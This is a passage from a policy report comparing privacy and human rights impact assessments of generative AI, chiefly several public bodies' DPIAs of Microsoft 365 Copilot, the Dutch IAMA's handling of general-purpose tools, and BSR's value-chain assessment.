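The same report includes a case outside generative AI in which the regulator did make a final finding against a DPIA. Ireland's Department of Social Protection had used facial templates, which are measurements of a face, to register people for a public services card. In June 2025 the regulator found that the department's DPIA lacked details that the GDPR requires on necessity and proportionality and on risks. Those are two of the four areas in which the ICO had provisionally faulted Snap. The regulator also found that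 the department had no valid legal basis for the processing, an issue the ICO had not addressed. It imposed fines of €550,000 for all of its findings together and ordered the department to stop processing the biometric data within nine months unless it could identify a valid basis. The department has appealed. The case suggests that Article 35 does not prevent a regulator from examining the assessment and the lawfulness of the processing together.

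Most of the AI work done by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) happens outside formal inquiries. The regulator discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025, according to a deputy commissioner's remarks reported in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* (Linkomies, 2026). AI accounted for a quarter of all its contacts with controllers, and 79% of those concerned generative AI. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (DPC, 2026) describes this work as a voluntary arrangement, separate from inquiries, that lets the regulator influence a product's design before any processing starts.

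The main advantage of this model is timing. A regulator that sees a plan months before launch can ask for a different design while the plan is still easy to change. Snap, by contrast, first met with the ICO about My AI the day after the full UK launch, when the company had the least reason to change anything. The model's weakness is that companies can decline to take part. Those most likely to decline may be companies like Luka, which had no EU establishment that the Italian authority could verify and did not respond to the formal charges against it.

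## One product assessed several times: Microsoft 365 Copilot

The My AI case doesn't show how the assessment would have differed if someone had tested the product for it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, offers a comparison, because several public bodies assessed it between 2024 and 2026 and much of what they wrote is public. Dutch assessors tested the product, recorded the data it sent to Microsoft and asked Microsoft for copies of personal data. British bodies relied mostly on Microsoft's own descriptions.

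Copilot is a paid add-on to Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (Davenport, 2025), written for NHS England, which oversees England's health service, describes how Copilot answers a request. An employee types a prompt, such as a request for a project summary. Copilot finds relevant material using Microsoft Graph, a service that links an organisation's files, emails, chats and calendars. It sends the prompt and the material to a large language model, processes the model's reply further and shows the employee the result. If web search is on, Copilot may also turn the prompt into a Bing query.

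The employer is normally the controller and Microsoft a processor, so the employer has to write the DPIA. Unlike Snap, which built the chatbot it assessed, an employer that buys Copilot depends on Microsoft to explain what data Microsoft collects, how long it keeps it and how its filters work.

### What the Dutch assessors tested

Two Dutch organisations published assessments in December 2024. SLM Rijk is the Ministry of Justice team that manages the central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. SURF is the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions. SURF worked with the consultancy Privacy Company and published a 213-page report. According to the trade publication Computable, the assessors tested the paid education version in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. Microsoft sold that version only for adult users, so SURF did not assess risks to children.

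PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025) describes the methods in more detail, drawing on the 217-page update that followed nine months later. The assessors intercepted network traffic while they used Copilot on Windows, on macOS and in a browser. They found 208 types of telemetry event, short records that software automatically sends to its maker about how it is running and what the user is doing. They also tested what Microsoft would hand over under the GDPR's right of access, which lets people obtain a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them.

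To test the answers, the assessors stored ten articles in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, and asked Copilot questions. When they asked about international data transfers, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but gave the same stored article as the source for all five. PPC Land reports that the assessors' results also included wrong attributions and papers that did not exist. This is a data protection problem as well as a nuisance for researchers, because if Copilot credits a real person with an invented paper, it has produced inaccurate personal data about that person.

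The assessors rated four risks as high:

- Copilot was likely to generate inaccurate or incomplete personal data, and users who trusted it would not notice.
- People who asked Microsoft for the data about their use of Copilot received incomplete and incomprehensible replies.
- Microsoft did not make clear which personal data it collected about that use, so organisations had too little control over data that Microsoft said it needed to run the service.
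- Microsoft kept diagnostic data, the technical records of how people use its software, for too long or for unclear periods.

Only the first of these is specific to generative AI. The other three concern the data Microsoft gathers around the model, and a customer could raise similar objections to many cloud services. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo to government IT managers, attributed the high risks mainly to Microsoft's lack of transparency. Even the accuracy problem came partly from missing information, since organisations could not safeguard the accuracy of data if Microsoft did not explain how it processed them.

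SLM concluded that government bodies could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law. It did allow existing pilots to continue if they stayed manageable. By this it meant, for example, that a ministry should not roll the product out fully, use it for anything the AI Act classes as prohibited or high-risk, or choose a task aimed at processing personal data. SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being. (SLM had also begun an IAMA, the Dutch human rights assessment, but stopped it because the method did not suit a general-purpose system.)

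### Negotiating the ratings

SLM wrote in its memo that it had repeatedly contacted Microsoft and suggested specific remedies, but that Microsoft had made no concrete commitments. Talks were due to start in January 2025. Microsoft then sent SLM a letter with promises on all four concerns and a deadline of 4 April 2025. Belghmidi published the letter on Microsoft's Dutch website in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*.

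Microsoft's promises varied in strength. It would keep personal data in its diagnostic records for no more than 18 months, except where it needed the data longer for security or legal reasons. An organisation can check in April whether that retention policy exists. Microsoft would also publish more detailed categories of the data it collected, with their purposes and typical retention periods, and write a guide to help people read the replies to access requests. An organisation can check little about the promises on accuracy, which were to "discuss" an industry-wide standard and to "investigate options" for helping customers evaluate Copilot's answers themselves.

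Microsoft also wrote that it understood SLM would amend the DPIA "to reflect that these concerns have been addressed". Microsoft was thus negotiating over its own risk rating before it had carried out the measures. Wanting a better rating is not improper, and the prospect of one was probably SLM's main source of leverage. But the assessors then had to judge measures they had helped negotiate, for a product that many of their members wanted to use.

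Soon afterwards, de Ranitz wrote in *Microsoft Update*, a post on the same website, that Microsoft believed it had addressed the assessors' observations ahead of the deadline and was confident that the assessors could reassess the high risks. On accuracy, the post cited Microsoft's recent certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. That certification does not measure how often Copilot gets facts about people wrong.

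The assessors were only partly persuaded, and in September 2025 they lowered two of the four high risks to medium and the other two to low. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium and nine low risks. SURF's first report listed four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, also eleven, so the assessors appear to have changed the ratings more than the list of risks.

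SURF no longer advised against all use, but told institutions to exercise restraint and to weigh each kind of use separately. Privacy Company's nine low ratings apply only if the institution takes the recommended measures. It must write a clear policy on generative AI, choose privacy-friendly settings, block Copilot's access to Bing and seriously monitor the quality of work that people produce with it.

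Some of the improvement also depended on Microsoft's promises. Privacy Company wrote that Microsoft had "taken or announced" measures, and that some were not yet sufficient or could not yet be verified. Microsoft had promised to add "friction" to the screen, meaning small obstacles that prompt people to check an answer. According to PPC Land, it had not yet introduced these changes and kept the details confidential. SURF planned to look again after six months and warned that the medium risks could become high if Microsoft did too little.

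Writing for Microsoft in May 2026, Kimmijser (2026) reported in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that SLM and SURF had reassessed Copilot, left their advice unchanged and again found two medium risks, accuracy and retention. If so, neither risk fell by a full grade in eight months of further work.

Microsoft's summary deserves some caution, because the company presented the previous result favourably. In the heading of its September announcement, Microsoft (2025) wrote that SLM and SURF "advise responsible adoption", whereas Privacy Company began its heading for the same advice with "Exercise restraint". Both headings are defensible, but an IT manager who read only the headings would draw different conclusions from them.

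### Inaccurate answers and 18 months of records

Copilot may be inaccurate by inventing something about a person or by leaving something out. Omissions are harder to spot, and Microsoft's safeguards can cause them. Microsoft filters Copilot's answers for harmful content and has added a Workplace Harms filter. According to Kimmijser, this filter helps prevent the model from judging employees or drawing conclusions about them from workplace communications. A manager who asks Copilot which team member is laziest, for example, should not get a name. Kimmijser says Microsoft developed the filter in dialogue with works councils, which represent employees.

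The filter is a sensible protection, but if it removes too much, an answer about a person may be incomplete without the reader knowing. At the time of the 2025 update, Microsoft had published four sentences about the filter's purpose, and customers could not adjust it or switch it off, so the assessors could not establish what it blocked. Privacy Company cited the lack of information and controls as one reason for leaving the accuracy risk at medium.

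Microsoft replied that Copilot supports people and does not make decisions for them. It said that users should review the output and that organisations must make sure users understand they are working with generative AI. De Ranitz had earlier called this a shared responsibility. Microsoft is right that no language model can guarantee accurate answers and that a careful reader will catch some mistakes. However, the assessors had objected that users trust the answers too much to notice mistakes. Telling users to check the output helps only if they do so, and Microsoft's published replies contain no figures on how many do.

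The other medium risk concerns Microsoft's diagnostic data. Microsoft's *Required service data* explains that these records contain none of the content that users write, but may contain pseudonymised identifiers, which are codes that stand in for a user's name. Microsoft therefore treats the records as personal data. One record reveals little, but 18 months of detailed records of when someone used which function could show quite closely how that person works, and may make it possible to identify them. PPC Land reports that SURF's analysis identified this risk of re-identification and suggested that 18 months was longer than necessary to keep the records.

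Kimmijser replies that the data keep the service secure, up to date and working, that they do not include customer data, and that 18 months is a maximum. But "customer data" is Microsoft's term for the content its customers supply, so excluding it does not remove the risk to employees from records about them. Calling 18 months a maximum also does not show that Microsoft needs the data for that long. According to PPC Land, Microsoft has said it may need them for the full 18 months for the three purposes its customers have agreed to. A customer can shorten the period by deleting a user's account, but this is impractical while that person still works there.

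The retention limit in Microsoft's first letter therefore became one of the two remaining problems. The Dutch negotiators had obtained a definite retention period where the length had been uncertain, and could then object that it was too long. That was still progress, since an assessor cannot judge whether an unknown period is proportionate.

### The ICO assesses its own pilot

In 2024 the ICO, the regulator that had examined Snap's DPIAs, wanted to try Copilot itself. *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (Yacomine, 2024) is its draft assessment of a pilot with about 30 users. Staff would use Copilot to summarise meetings and long email chains, draft articles and replies, and look for trends in spreadsheets. The first version is dated 22 August, three months after the ICO's decision on Snap. The last recorded change is from 23 October and the final sign-off is blank, so the document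 shows an assessment in progress rather than the ICO's settled view.

Most of the draft's 169 pages are appendices, and nearly all the appendices that Yacomine cites are Microsoft documents. They include a product overview, contract terms, a privacy page and a guide to generative AI and the GDPR for the public sector. The ICO had also done some internal testing, which Yacomine describes as checking whether the tool worked as expected and whether the ICO could activate it on its existing systems. The draft contains no test of whether Copilot's answers about people were correct.

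The effects are clearest in the section on necessity and proportionality, where Yacomine wrote that Copilot "only processes personal data that is necessary for providing its services". That may describe what Microsoft intends, but a controller has to explain why it needs the service. Reviewers acting for the ICO's data protection officer objected that there was "no real explanation of necessity". The project team then added that automation would free staff for more valuable work. This gives a reason for using Copilot, but the team did not estimate the time saved.

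The reviewers also criticised the section on accuracy. The team had answered yes to the question of whether the ICO was satisfied that the personal data were accurate, explaining that the people responsible for the ICO's existing files would continue to keep them accurate. But Copilot can produce an inaccurate summary of an accurate file. The reviewers noted that the team was mostly assuming accuracy and did not have enough evidence for its expected risk score of 6, or medium.

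The team's risk score of six for inaccurate data is impact multiplied by probability, each scored from one to five, so one must be two and the other three. Under the ICO's criteria, the team must have expected inaccurate data to cause people either minor inconvenience several times a year or significant inconvenience about once a year. The pilot's 30 users could have tested this expectation by logging mistakes and their consequences. The team instead pointed to the warning Copilot attaches to its answers, future training, and the citations that let users check the original documents.

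The Dutch test with the five papers shows how much the last safeguard depends on the user. Each paper came with a citation, and anyone who opened it would have found the wrong article. A user who didn't open the citation might have trusted the answer more because it had one.

Other gaps were more basic. The ICO's cyber security team had not completed a security assessment, which the reviewers called vital. The project team accepted this and listed the assessment as a task to finish before processing began. The reviewers also asked for more detail on what the ICO would use Copilot for. The team formally accepted this too, but replied that Microsoft kept changing the product, so any list would soon be out of date. Article 35 still requires a description of the processing, and the ICO could have limited its pilot to a fixed list of tasks, whatever features Microsoft added.

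The ICO released the draft with its risk table blacked out under "Section 31", apparently the exemption in the UK's Freedom of Information Act that protects law enforcement and regulatory work. Outsiders know about the accuracy score only because the reviewers quoted it. The statement of residual risk contains no rating. Yacomine's team wrote that it was keeping the number of participants low, that the technology was new to the ICO and that "we are essentially learning". If the residual risk had been high, the ICO's own template would have required the team to consult the ICO as regulator, through the same process as any outside organisation.

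The reviewers did their job by finding the draft's mistakes, and a pilot with 30 people is a reasonable way to learn about a new tool. But they had to send back a section on necessity and a risk score for lack of reasons or evidence, and the ICO had given Snap much the same criticism. If the regulator's staff find it hard to assess a purchased AI product from the supplier's documents, a small council will find it at least as hard.

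### NHS England and a shared system

NHS England's decision affected many health organisations, which share an installation of Microsoft's office software called NHS.net Connect. NHS England drafted a DPIA for a Copilot pilot in October 2024 and revised it in July 2025 to make Copilot available across the whole system. It wrote the document partly to help local organisations with their own assessments.

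Davenport lists five risks: weak permissions let Copilot show people information they should not see; this leads to data breaches; someone misuses the data after a breach; people keep access rights after they change jobs; and web searches send data outside the UK and the EU. The rating before safeguards is low for misuse and medium for the other four. After safeguards, it is low for the first four and "TBC" (to be confirmed) for web searches.

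The list has no separate risk for inaccurate answers. In the DPIA, Davenport warns users to check Copilot's output for inaccuracies and bias, and bans its use for diagnosis or treatment decisions. But without an entry in the risk table, nobody had to estimate how often mistakes would occur or decide whether the safeguards were enough. The form's question about accuracy concerns data collected from individuals, so Davenport answered it by explaining who keeps staff records and directories up to date.

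The section on permissions is much stronger, because it uses knowledge of NHS England's own system. If someone sets a file to "public" in NHS.net Connect, every user of the system can open it, including those at other organisations, and it can appear in their Copilot answers. NHS England therefore planned to block Copilot from reading files labelled "Official Sensitive". A general test of Copilot, like the one in the Netherlands, could not have shown how health organisations in England had set up their shared files.

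Three of the ratings are questionable. NHS England rated the severity of misuse after a data breach as "minimal", while acknowledging that the system might contain some patient data and staff records. It also lowered the risk rating for outdated access rights to low, partly because a new procedure creates a fresh account when an employee moves to another organisation. But in the same table of the July document, it scheduled the first trials of the migration to that procedure for late August and the main migration for late September, so the rating relied partly on a safeguard that was not yet in place.

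On the web search entry, Davenport explains that a Bing query could contain personal data and that NHS England could not control where Microsoft processed it. The proposed measure was to reconsider whether to keep web search switched on, and a comment in the margin reads "Pending decision". The document still names the responsible manager under a statement that he or she has approved the residual risks, although one of those risks had no rating. In the Netherlands, SURF told institutions to block the same feature.

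### Microsoft helps its customers write the assessment

In June 2025 Microsoft began offering *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025), a template to help public bodies that want to use Copilot start their own assessments. There is another version for companies. Microsoft adapted the structure from a sample form by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In its announcement, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it hoped to make customers' compliance "as friction-free as possible".

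The template is useful because Microsoft knows how the product works, and hundreds of customers should not each have to piece together the same description of the data flow. But it also lets Microsoft influence which problems customers think about. The Dutch assessors found Microsoft's explanations of its diagnostic data inadequate, and a customer who starts from Microsoft's account will find it harder to notice what is missing.

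The table compares the template with the four assessments.

| Document | Main risks | Evidence | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLM and SURF, December 2024 | Inaccurate personal data; unclear data collection; poor replies to access requests; retention of diagnostic data | Product tests, network traffic, access requests, talks with Microsoft | Four high; SURF also lists seven groups of smaller risks |
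| SURF update, September 2025 | Inaccurate personal data; 18-month retention; nine lower risks | Product tests, network traffic, Microsoft's new explanations and promises | Two medium, nine low |
| ICO draft, August to October 2024 | Accuracy and access to files; the full list is redacted | Microsoft's documents, a check that the tool worked, internal review | Accuracy medium, which reviewers questioned; no overall rating |
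| NHS England, July 2025 | Access to files; breaches; misuse; outdated permissions; data leaving the UK and EU | Microsoft's documents, knowledge of its own system, feedback from a pilot | Four low, one undecided |
| Microsoft's template, June 2025 | For the customer to identify | Microsoft's form and the customer's account of its own use | For the customer to rate |

The bodies that tested the product gave it the worst ratings. This is consistent with paper reviews being too lenient but does not prove it, because the assessments also differ in date, rating scale, and the licence and settings they covered. SLM and SURF wanted concessions from Microsoft, which may have made them stricter, while the ICO and NHS England teams were introducing a product their own organisations had decided to try.

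### How one assessment becomes another's assurance

Few schools or town councils could intercept network traffic or persuade Microsoft to change a retention policy, so it makes sense for a central body to do this work once. De Ranitz describes the Dutch DPIA as an overarching assessment meant to support the DPIAs that individual organisations write for their own uses.

The findings spread quickly. The association of Dutch secondary schools passed SURF's advice on to school boards on 18 December and recommended that they too avoid Copilot for now, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024). In January, Erasmus Magazine reported the warning to university staff and students in Rotterdam in *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025). IBD, the information security service for Dutch municipalities, built on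 SLM's report in its *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025). It told municipalities to restrict access to their files and to limit the storage of prompts and answers, since it was unclear how long Microsoft kept these.

IBD's note shows what a good intermediary can add. Microsoft's privacy page says that Copilot shows employees only material they already have permission to view, and both the ICO and NHS England relied on that assurance. IBD warned that Copilot could reach poorly protected documents even when the user was not supposed to have access. Both statements can be true. Suppose someone in a town hall mistakenly shared a folder of sick notes with all staff years ago. Every employee has permission to open it, but nobody knows it is there until Copilot quotes from it. Copilot has stayed within the permissions, as Microsoft says it does, but has made the old mistake much more harmful.

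A negative finding is fairly safe to reuse. A school board that follows SURF's advice to wait may lose some convenience, but it takes on no new risk from Copilot. A positive finding applies only under the conditions in which the assessors reached it. SURF assessed adult users of the education licence, so its improved 2025 ratings are of little use for judging the risks to pupils. Child rights auditors have looked at Copilot in classrooms separately. SURF's ratings also depend on the institution having blocked Bing, trained its users and written a policy.

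Some bodies do spell out which assessment covers what. NHS England told local organisations to write DPIAs for their own use cases, and its *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA*, last edited in May 2026, advises them to consider separate ones for specific uses. In New Zealand, the Public Service Commission's *M365 Copilot Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) relies on an earlier assessment of Microsoft's office software and considers only whether Copilot materially changes the position. The ICO had done much the same in its draft. Relying on an earlier assessment avoids repetition, but any error in it carries over into the later one, and the later reviewers have little reason to look for it.

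Suppliers reuse assessments too. Kimmijser presents Copilot as the only AI product in the Netherlands to have undergone a full DPIA, and recommends "a validated solution" over tools that employees bring to work. A DPIA does not certify a product, and this one, by Microsoft's own account, ended with two medium risks. Microsoft reasonably argues that an employee who pastes a confidential letter into a private chatbot account may create a greater risk than one who uses Copilot, but confirming this would require assessing the alternatives as well.

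Borrowed assessments also go out of date. Denmark's government produced its own 245-page DPIA of Copilot, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (Økonomistyrelsen og Statens It, 2026). The first version is dated 1 December 2025, and the second, with revised content and annexes, followed less than three months later. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature* describes a setting called flex routing that lets the language model process European customers' requests outside the EU, and advises that customers who keep it on may need a DPIA for that change alone. An organisation that copied an earlier answer about where Microsoft processes its data would now have to check the setting.

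### What the tests revealed and what stayed hidden

Access requests are the clearest example of something that a review on paper missed. The ICO's form asked whether there was a way to give people access to their personal data, and the project team answered yes, perhaps thinking of the files and prompts that the ICO itself held. The Dutch assessors asked Microsoft for the diagnostic data and found the reply incomplete and incomprehensible, which they would not have learned by checking only that a request procedure existed. Microsoft later explained that some fields were empty because it did not collect those data, and promised a reading guide.

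The same goes for the diagnostic data in general. Yacomine's inventory covers the ICO's own files, users' exchanges with Copilot, and usage data that ICO administrators can see, with retention periods of 7 days for prompts, 30 days for usage reports and 90 days for audit records. Davenport gives 180 days for prompts and answers in the NHS. Neither lists the records Microsoft keeps for up to 18 months. The British teams described the data they could control through their own settings, while the Dutch assessors looked for the rest by monitoring the data that left the computer.

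The ICO's reviewers found the accuracy problem through careful reading, without testing, but they could not say how serious it was. The Dutch tests added a little more by producing concrete failures that Microsoft had to respond to. A few bad answers show that such errors happen but not how often, and the published accuracy ratings are not based on an error rate. The assessors could have measured one by asking several hundred questions about people whose details they already knew, and they could have repeated the test after each of Microsoft's changes.

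No assessor could see what happens to data on Microsoft's servers, because network traffic shows only what a computer sends to Microsoft. Customers have to rely on Microsoft's contract and its word that it does not use their prompts to train the underlying models. The assessors also could not inspect the data OpenAI had used to train the language model. If the model contains a false claim about a public figure, an assessor will find it only by happening to ask the right question.

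The effects of long and widespread use were equally hard to see. Copilot draws on an organisation's own documents, and people save what it writes. A mistake in the minutes of a meeting could therefore become a source for next month's summary, which would cite a genuine file for it. A pilot with 30 users or a few weeks of testing is unlikely to show how often that happens. SURF tried to gather evidence from everyday use by asking institutions to send it copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data. But people will report only the mistakes they notice, and SURF had warned in its first assessment that users often would not notice errors.

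## Human rights assessments of a product and of the whole industry

The Dutch DPIA of Copilot covered harms from the use of personal data, but an AI assistant can affect people in other ways. If officials let it draft their letters, for example, citizens may receive explanations they cannot follow, and officials may slowly lose the skill of writing sound decisions. In 2024 SLM Rijk therefore began a second assessment of Copilot using the IAMA, the Dutch government's human rights assessment for algorithms. The AI Act did not require a human rights assessment of Copilot, but SLM Rijk wanted to gain experience with the method.

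SLM stopped the IAMA before finishing it. In a December 2024 memo, it wrote that the IAMA in its current form was less suitable for a general-purpose system such as Copilot, and that such systems needed additional evaluation methods. SLM planned to look for these methods and for guidance from the EU's AI Office and the Dutch regulator. The memo lists four high risks involving personal data but contains no findings from the IAMA about particular rights, such as equal treatment or freedom of expression.

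It is unclear whether SLM resumed the work. The memo describes the assessment as both "ended" and "temporarily stopped", and there is no public sign of a restart. The Copilot reassessment that Kimmijser reported in May 2026 was of the DPIA, not this assessment.

### A test that needs a purpose

Utrecht University developed the IAMA in 2021 for the Dutch interior ministry. Dutch lawmakers saw it mainly as a check on algorithms used to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and in 2022 the lower house asked the government to make it compulsory before any such use. A typical case is a program that selects benefit claims for a fraud check. The program does one job, and the agency that uses it may well have commissioned it and know which records the developers used.

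Version 1 of the IAMA had 57 questions, according to Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), who evaluated ten completed IAMAs for the ministry. Eight questions were about goals and conditions, 23 about the data and the algorithm, 19 about how the organisation would use the results, and seven about human rights. So 40% of the questions were about the data and the algorithm, the parts of Copilot that a customer knows least about.

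The goal takes up few questions, but much of the reasoning depends on it. The wording of version 2 makes this clear. In the new form, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), in *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, lead the assessment team through these steps:

1. The team states what problem the algorithm should solve and what its main and secondary goals are.
2. It explains why this type of algorithm suits those goals better than the alternatives.
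3. It chooses a measure of quality and decides what score is good enough.
4. It identifies the rights that the algorithm could harm and checks whether a specific law or court ruling already settles if the harm is justified.
5. If not, it rates the interference with each right as light, medium or serious, depending on how important the right is and how much of it would be left.
6. It returns to the goals from the first step and judges whether the algorithm is almost certain to achieve them, and whether something less harmful could do so too.

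The last two steps are linked because the more serious the interference, the more effective and indispensable the algorithm has to be. If the team cannot justify the algorithm by that standard, it has to start the design over.

Suppose a ministry assesses Copilot this way and gives the goal as "supporting staff in their office work". No single score can show whether Copilot is good enough, because writing a spreadsheet formula and summarising a disciplinary hearing call for different standards. The team also cannot say how seriously Copilot would interfere with people's rights, because that depends on what staff will type into it. With a goal this broad, Copilot will always count as effective because it is bound to help someone with something, so passing the test means very little.

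The team also has to say which sources of training data the developers used, whether those data were good enough, whether they represent the setting in which the organisation will use the algorithm, and whether all of them were necessary. A ministry that buys Copilot cannot answer any of these questions about the language model inside it, and neither could the Dutch DPIA assessors.

SLM could finish the DPIA because most of what it found did not depend on how people used Copilot. Microsoft collected diagnostic data whatever an official was drafting, and it kept them for the same length of time. But a DPIA also has to deal with purpose, in the part on necessity and proportionality, where the ICO's team ran into trouble with its own Copilot pilot. An undefined purpose is therefore a problem for DPIAs as well as the IAMA, but it is harder to avoid in the IAMA because so many of the later answers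 depend on the first one.

### How version 2 responds

The Dutch government released version 2 of the IAMA in February 2026. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) describes a simpler form that marks the questions corresponding to Article 27 of the AI Act, with guidance in a separate document. Organisations do not have to redo assessments they completed with version 1.

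Gerards and her co-authors write in the introduction to the form that it can be hard to apply to generative and general-purpose AI, because the user usually cannot find out how the supplier trained the model and because the assessment needs a clear purpose. They give practical advice in the guidance, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026).

The main recommendation is to assess specific use cases rather than the tool as a whole. Before starting on the form, the team should write down concrete use cases, each with its own goals. It should then consider what else people might do with the model, a problem known as function creep, and discuss how to keep them to the approved uses. In its 2024 memo, SLM had similarly told government bodies to start thinking about possible use cases for Copilot, even though they could not yet use it lawfully.

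For the questions about the model, the team should request documents from the supplier and, if possible, invite the supplier to take part in that section. Even so, Gerards and colleagues consider it almost impossible for someone filling in the form to identify a ready-made model's biases beforehand. They advise teams to assume it has some and look for them in the output. An image generator, for instance, usually depicts nurses as women and builders as men. For a chatbot, the team can mark each answer as right or wrong, or as helpful or unhelpful, and count the errors.

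This is good advice, and it moves the assessment towards testing, because a team can't count wrong answers without putting questions to the chatbot. The request for documents is weaker because it depends on the supplier's cooperation. According to the guidance, the AI Act sets formal requirements for instructions for use only for high-risk systems. For other systems, an explanation from the supplier is merely "desirable". A small municipality may be less likely to get one than a ministry that buys thousands of licences.

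### One chatbot, two assessments

A chatbot for civil servants is a realistic case. According to Digital Government's *Government departments opt for secure SSC-ICT AI chatbot* (2025), several Dutch ministries have chosen an assistant called Vlam-chat, which thousands of officials were due to receive in 2026. The example below is invented and does not describe Vlam-chat.

An agency that pays housing benefit might want to give its staff a chatbot. Following the new guidance, the team could pick two uses: turning officials' own notes of internal meetings into a one-page summary, and drafting replies to people who ask why the agency has cut their benefit.

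| Question in version 2 | "A chatbot for civil servants" | Summaries of internal meetings | Replies about benefit cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the goal? | To help staff | Halve the time spent on summaries | Reply within 5 working days instead of 15 |
| When is the quality good enough? | No single standard | No decision missing or wrong in 95% of summaries | Correct legal reason in 99% of drafts |
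| What happens if it makes a mistake? | Depends on the use | A colleague is misinformed and can check the notes | Someone may miss the deadline to object and lose money |
| Who is affected? | Potentially anyone | The people at the meeting and those they discussed | Benefit recipients, including people who read Dutch poorly |
| Could something else achieve the goal? | Too vague to say | Taking shorter notes | Standard paragraphs written by a lawyer |
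| Which data did the developers use to train the model? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Five of the six questions now have answers that someone can dispute and the team can test. Suppose the team has the chatbot draft replies to 300 old enquiries for which it knows the correct reply. If 12 drafts give the wrong legal reason, the error rate is 4%, four times the limit. At 20,000 enquiries a year, that would mean about 800 faulty drafts, and the agency would be relying on busy officials to spot them. The team could also send in the same enquiry under a Dutch and a Moroccan name and compare the tone and content of the replies. It might well approve the summaries and reject the letters, or choose the lawyer's standard paragraphs instead. If it had assessed the chatbot as a whole, it could only have accepted or refused both uses.

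The team has good reasons to leave out some risks. Nobody outside the agency receives a decision based on a meeting summary, so the team can largely set aside the rights to a reasoned decision and to challenge it. The guidance doesn't require a legal basis for an algorithm that supports internal processes and has no direct effect on people. For the letters, those rights become the main concern, and the risk that a summary might misquote a colleague no longer applies.

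The assessments miss other risks only because nobody chose to include them. A manager might paste two job applications into the same chatbot and ask which candidate is better. Recruitment is one of the high-risk areas in the AI Act, but neither assessment covers it. The team should consider this use when it reaches the question about function creep, and it can forbid such requests, try to block them or train staff. But people can type anything into a chatbot, and a written ban will not stop a manager in a hurry. Gerards and colleagues warn that an organisation that departs from the uses in the supplier's documentation may also have to take on the supplier's legal responsibilities.

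Splitting up the tool also makes it easier to overlook effects that build up. Version 2 includes a question on unwanted effects on society, and the guidance uses chatbots as its example. One government chatbot may do little harm, but if every public body replaced its staff with chatbots, citizens could lose access to a person and their relationship with the state might suffer. A team assessing meeting summaries at one agency has no particular reason to raise this and no power to do anything about it.

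The use-case approach therefore works best for organisations that intend to use a general tool in a few specific ways and can enforce those limits. It does not assess Copilot as Microsoft sells it, which SLM had attempted to do. If several ministries each had dozens of uses, somebody would have to decide which ones to assess, because each assessment takes several meetings.

### BSR's assessment of the value chain

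The consultancy BSR published *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* in February 2025, the same month as its guide to HRIAs. The assessment covers the whole industry, from the companies that supply training data to the person typing a question, rather than a single use. The AI Act's distinction between provider and deployer leaves out both ends of this chain.

BSR drew on published research, on interviews with companies at each stage and with researchers and civil society groups, and on assessments of generative AI products it had done for clients over the previous two years. Those assessments are confidential, so readers cannot check what BSR took from them. BSR consulted academics and organisations rather than a sample of the people affected. The UN Guiding Principles allow this where direct consultation is impossible, and it is hard to see how anyone could consult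 billions of people.

The assessment groups the risks under six headings: equality and non-discrimination; access to information; privacy; economic, social and cultural rights; bodily integrity; and freedom of thought and opinion. The harms BSR mentions include prejudiced answers about minorities, personal data that resurface in a model's output, dangerous instructions, fake sexual images (which mostly target women and children), and the loss of creative jobs. A DPIA might overlook the lost jobs, since an illustrator can lose work to an image generator that holds no data about her.

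BSR had already worked on a list of such harms with the B-Tech Project, a programme on technology and business at the UN human rights office. Their *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI* sorts harms by the right they affect. Assessors who use it as a checklist are less likely to overlook rights unrelated to privacy. But it doesn't estimate how often any of these harms occurs in a given product. BSR based its assessment on three papers, including the taxonomy, so similarities between the assessment and the taxonomy are not independent confirmation.

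The table shows how BSR divides the industry and what it expects of each group.

| Stage | What they do | How their choices can affect people | What BSR expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Sell, select or create training data | Personal or unrepresentative data can affect every product built on the model | Respect rights when selecting, labelling and documenting data |
| Foundation model developers | Train general-purpose models | Their safeguards reach many products but can also block legitimate uses | Use their influence as customers over suppliers; cooperate with companies further down the chain |
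| Downstream developers | Build products on the models | They decide on filters and other safeguards in the product | Add safeguards suited to the product, with information from the model's developer |
| Deployers | Offer the products to users or staff | They choose the setting, which creates risks of its own | Identify problems in their own setting and alert the developers |
| Individual users | Type requests | Their requests influence the output | No recommendations of their own |

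One company can appear at several stages. BSR puts OpenAI at three of them: supplier, foundation model developer and deployer.

Deployers are in the best position to see a harm, but many are small and lack the money or technical skill to fix it. Model developers have the skill but don't know what people will use their models for. To stop a chatbot from producing hate speech, one company may have to clean the training data, another train the model further, and a third improve the product's filter. An impact assessment by any one of them will cover only part of the solution.

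### Severity without a setting

BSR ranks harms by scale, scope and remediability, as its guide recommends. When applied to a whole industry, this method has the same problem that the IAMA had with Copilot.

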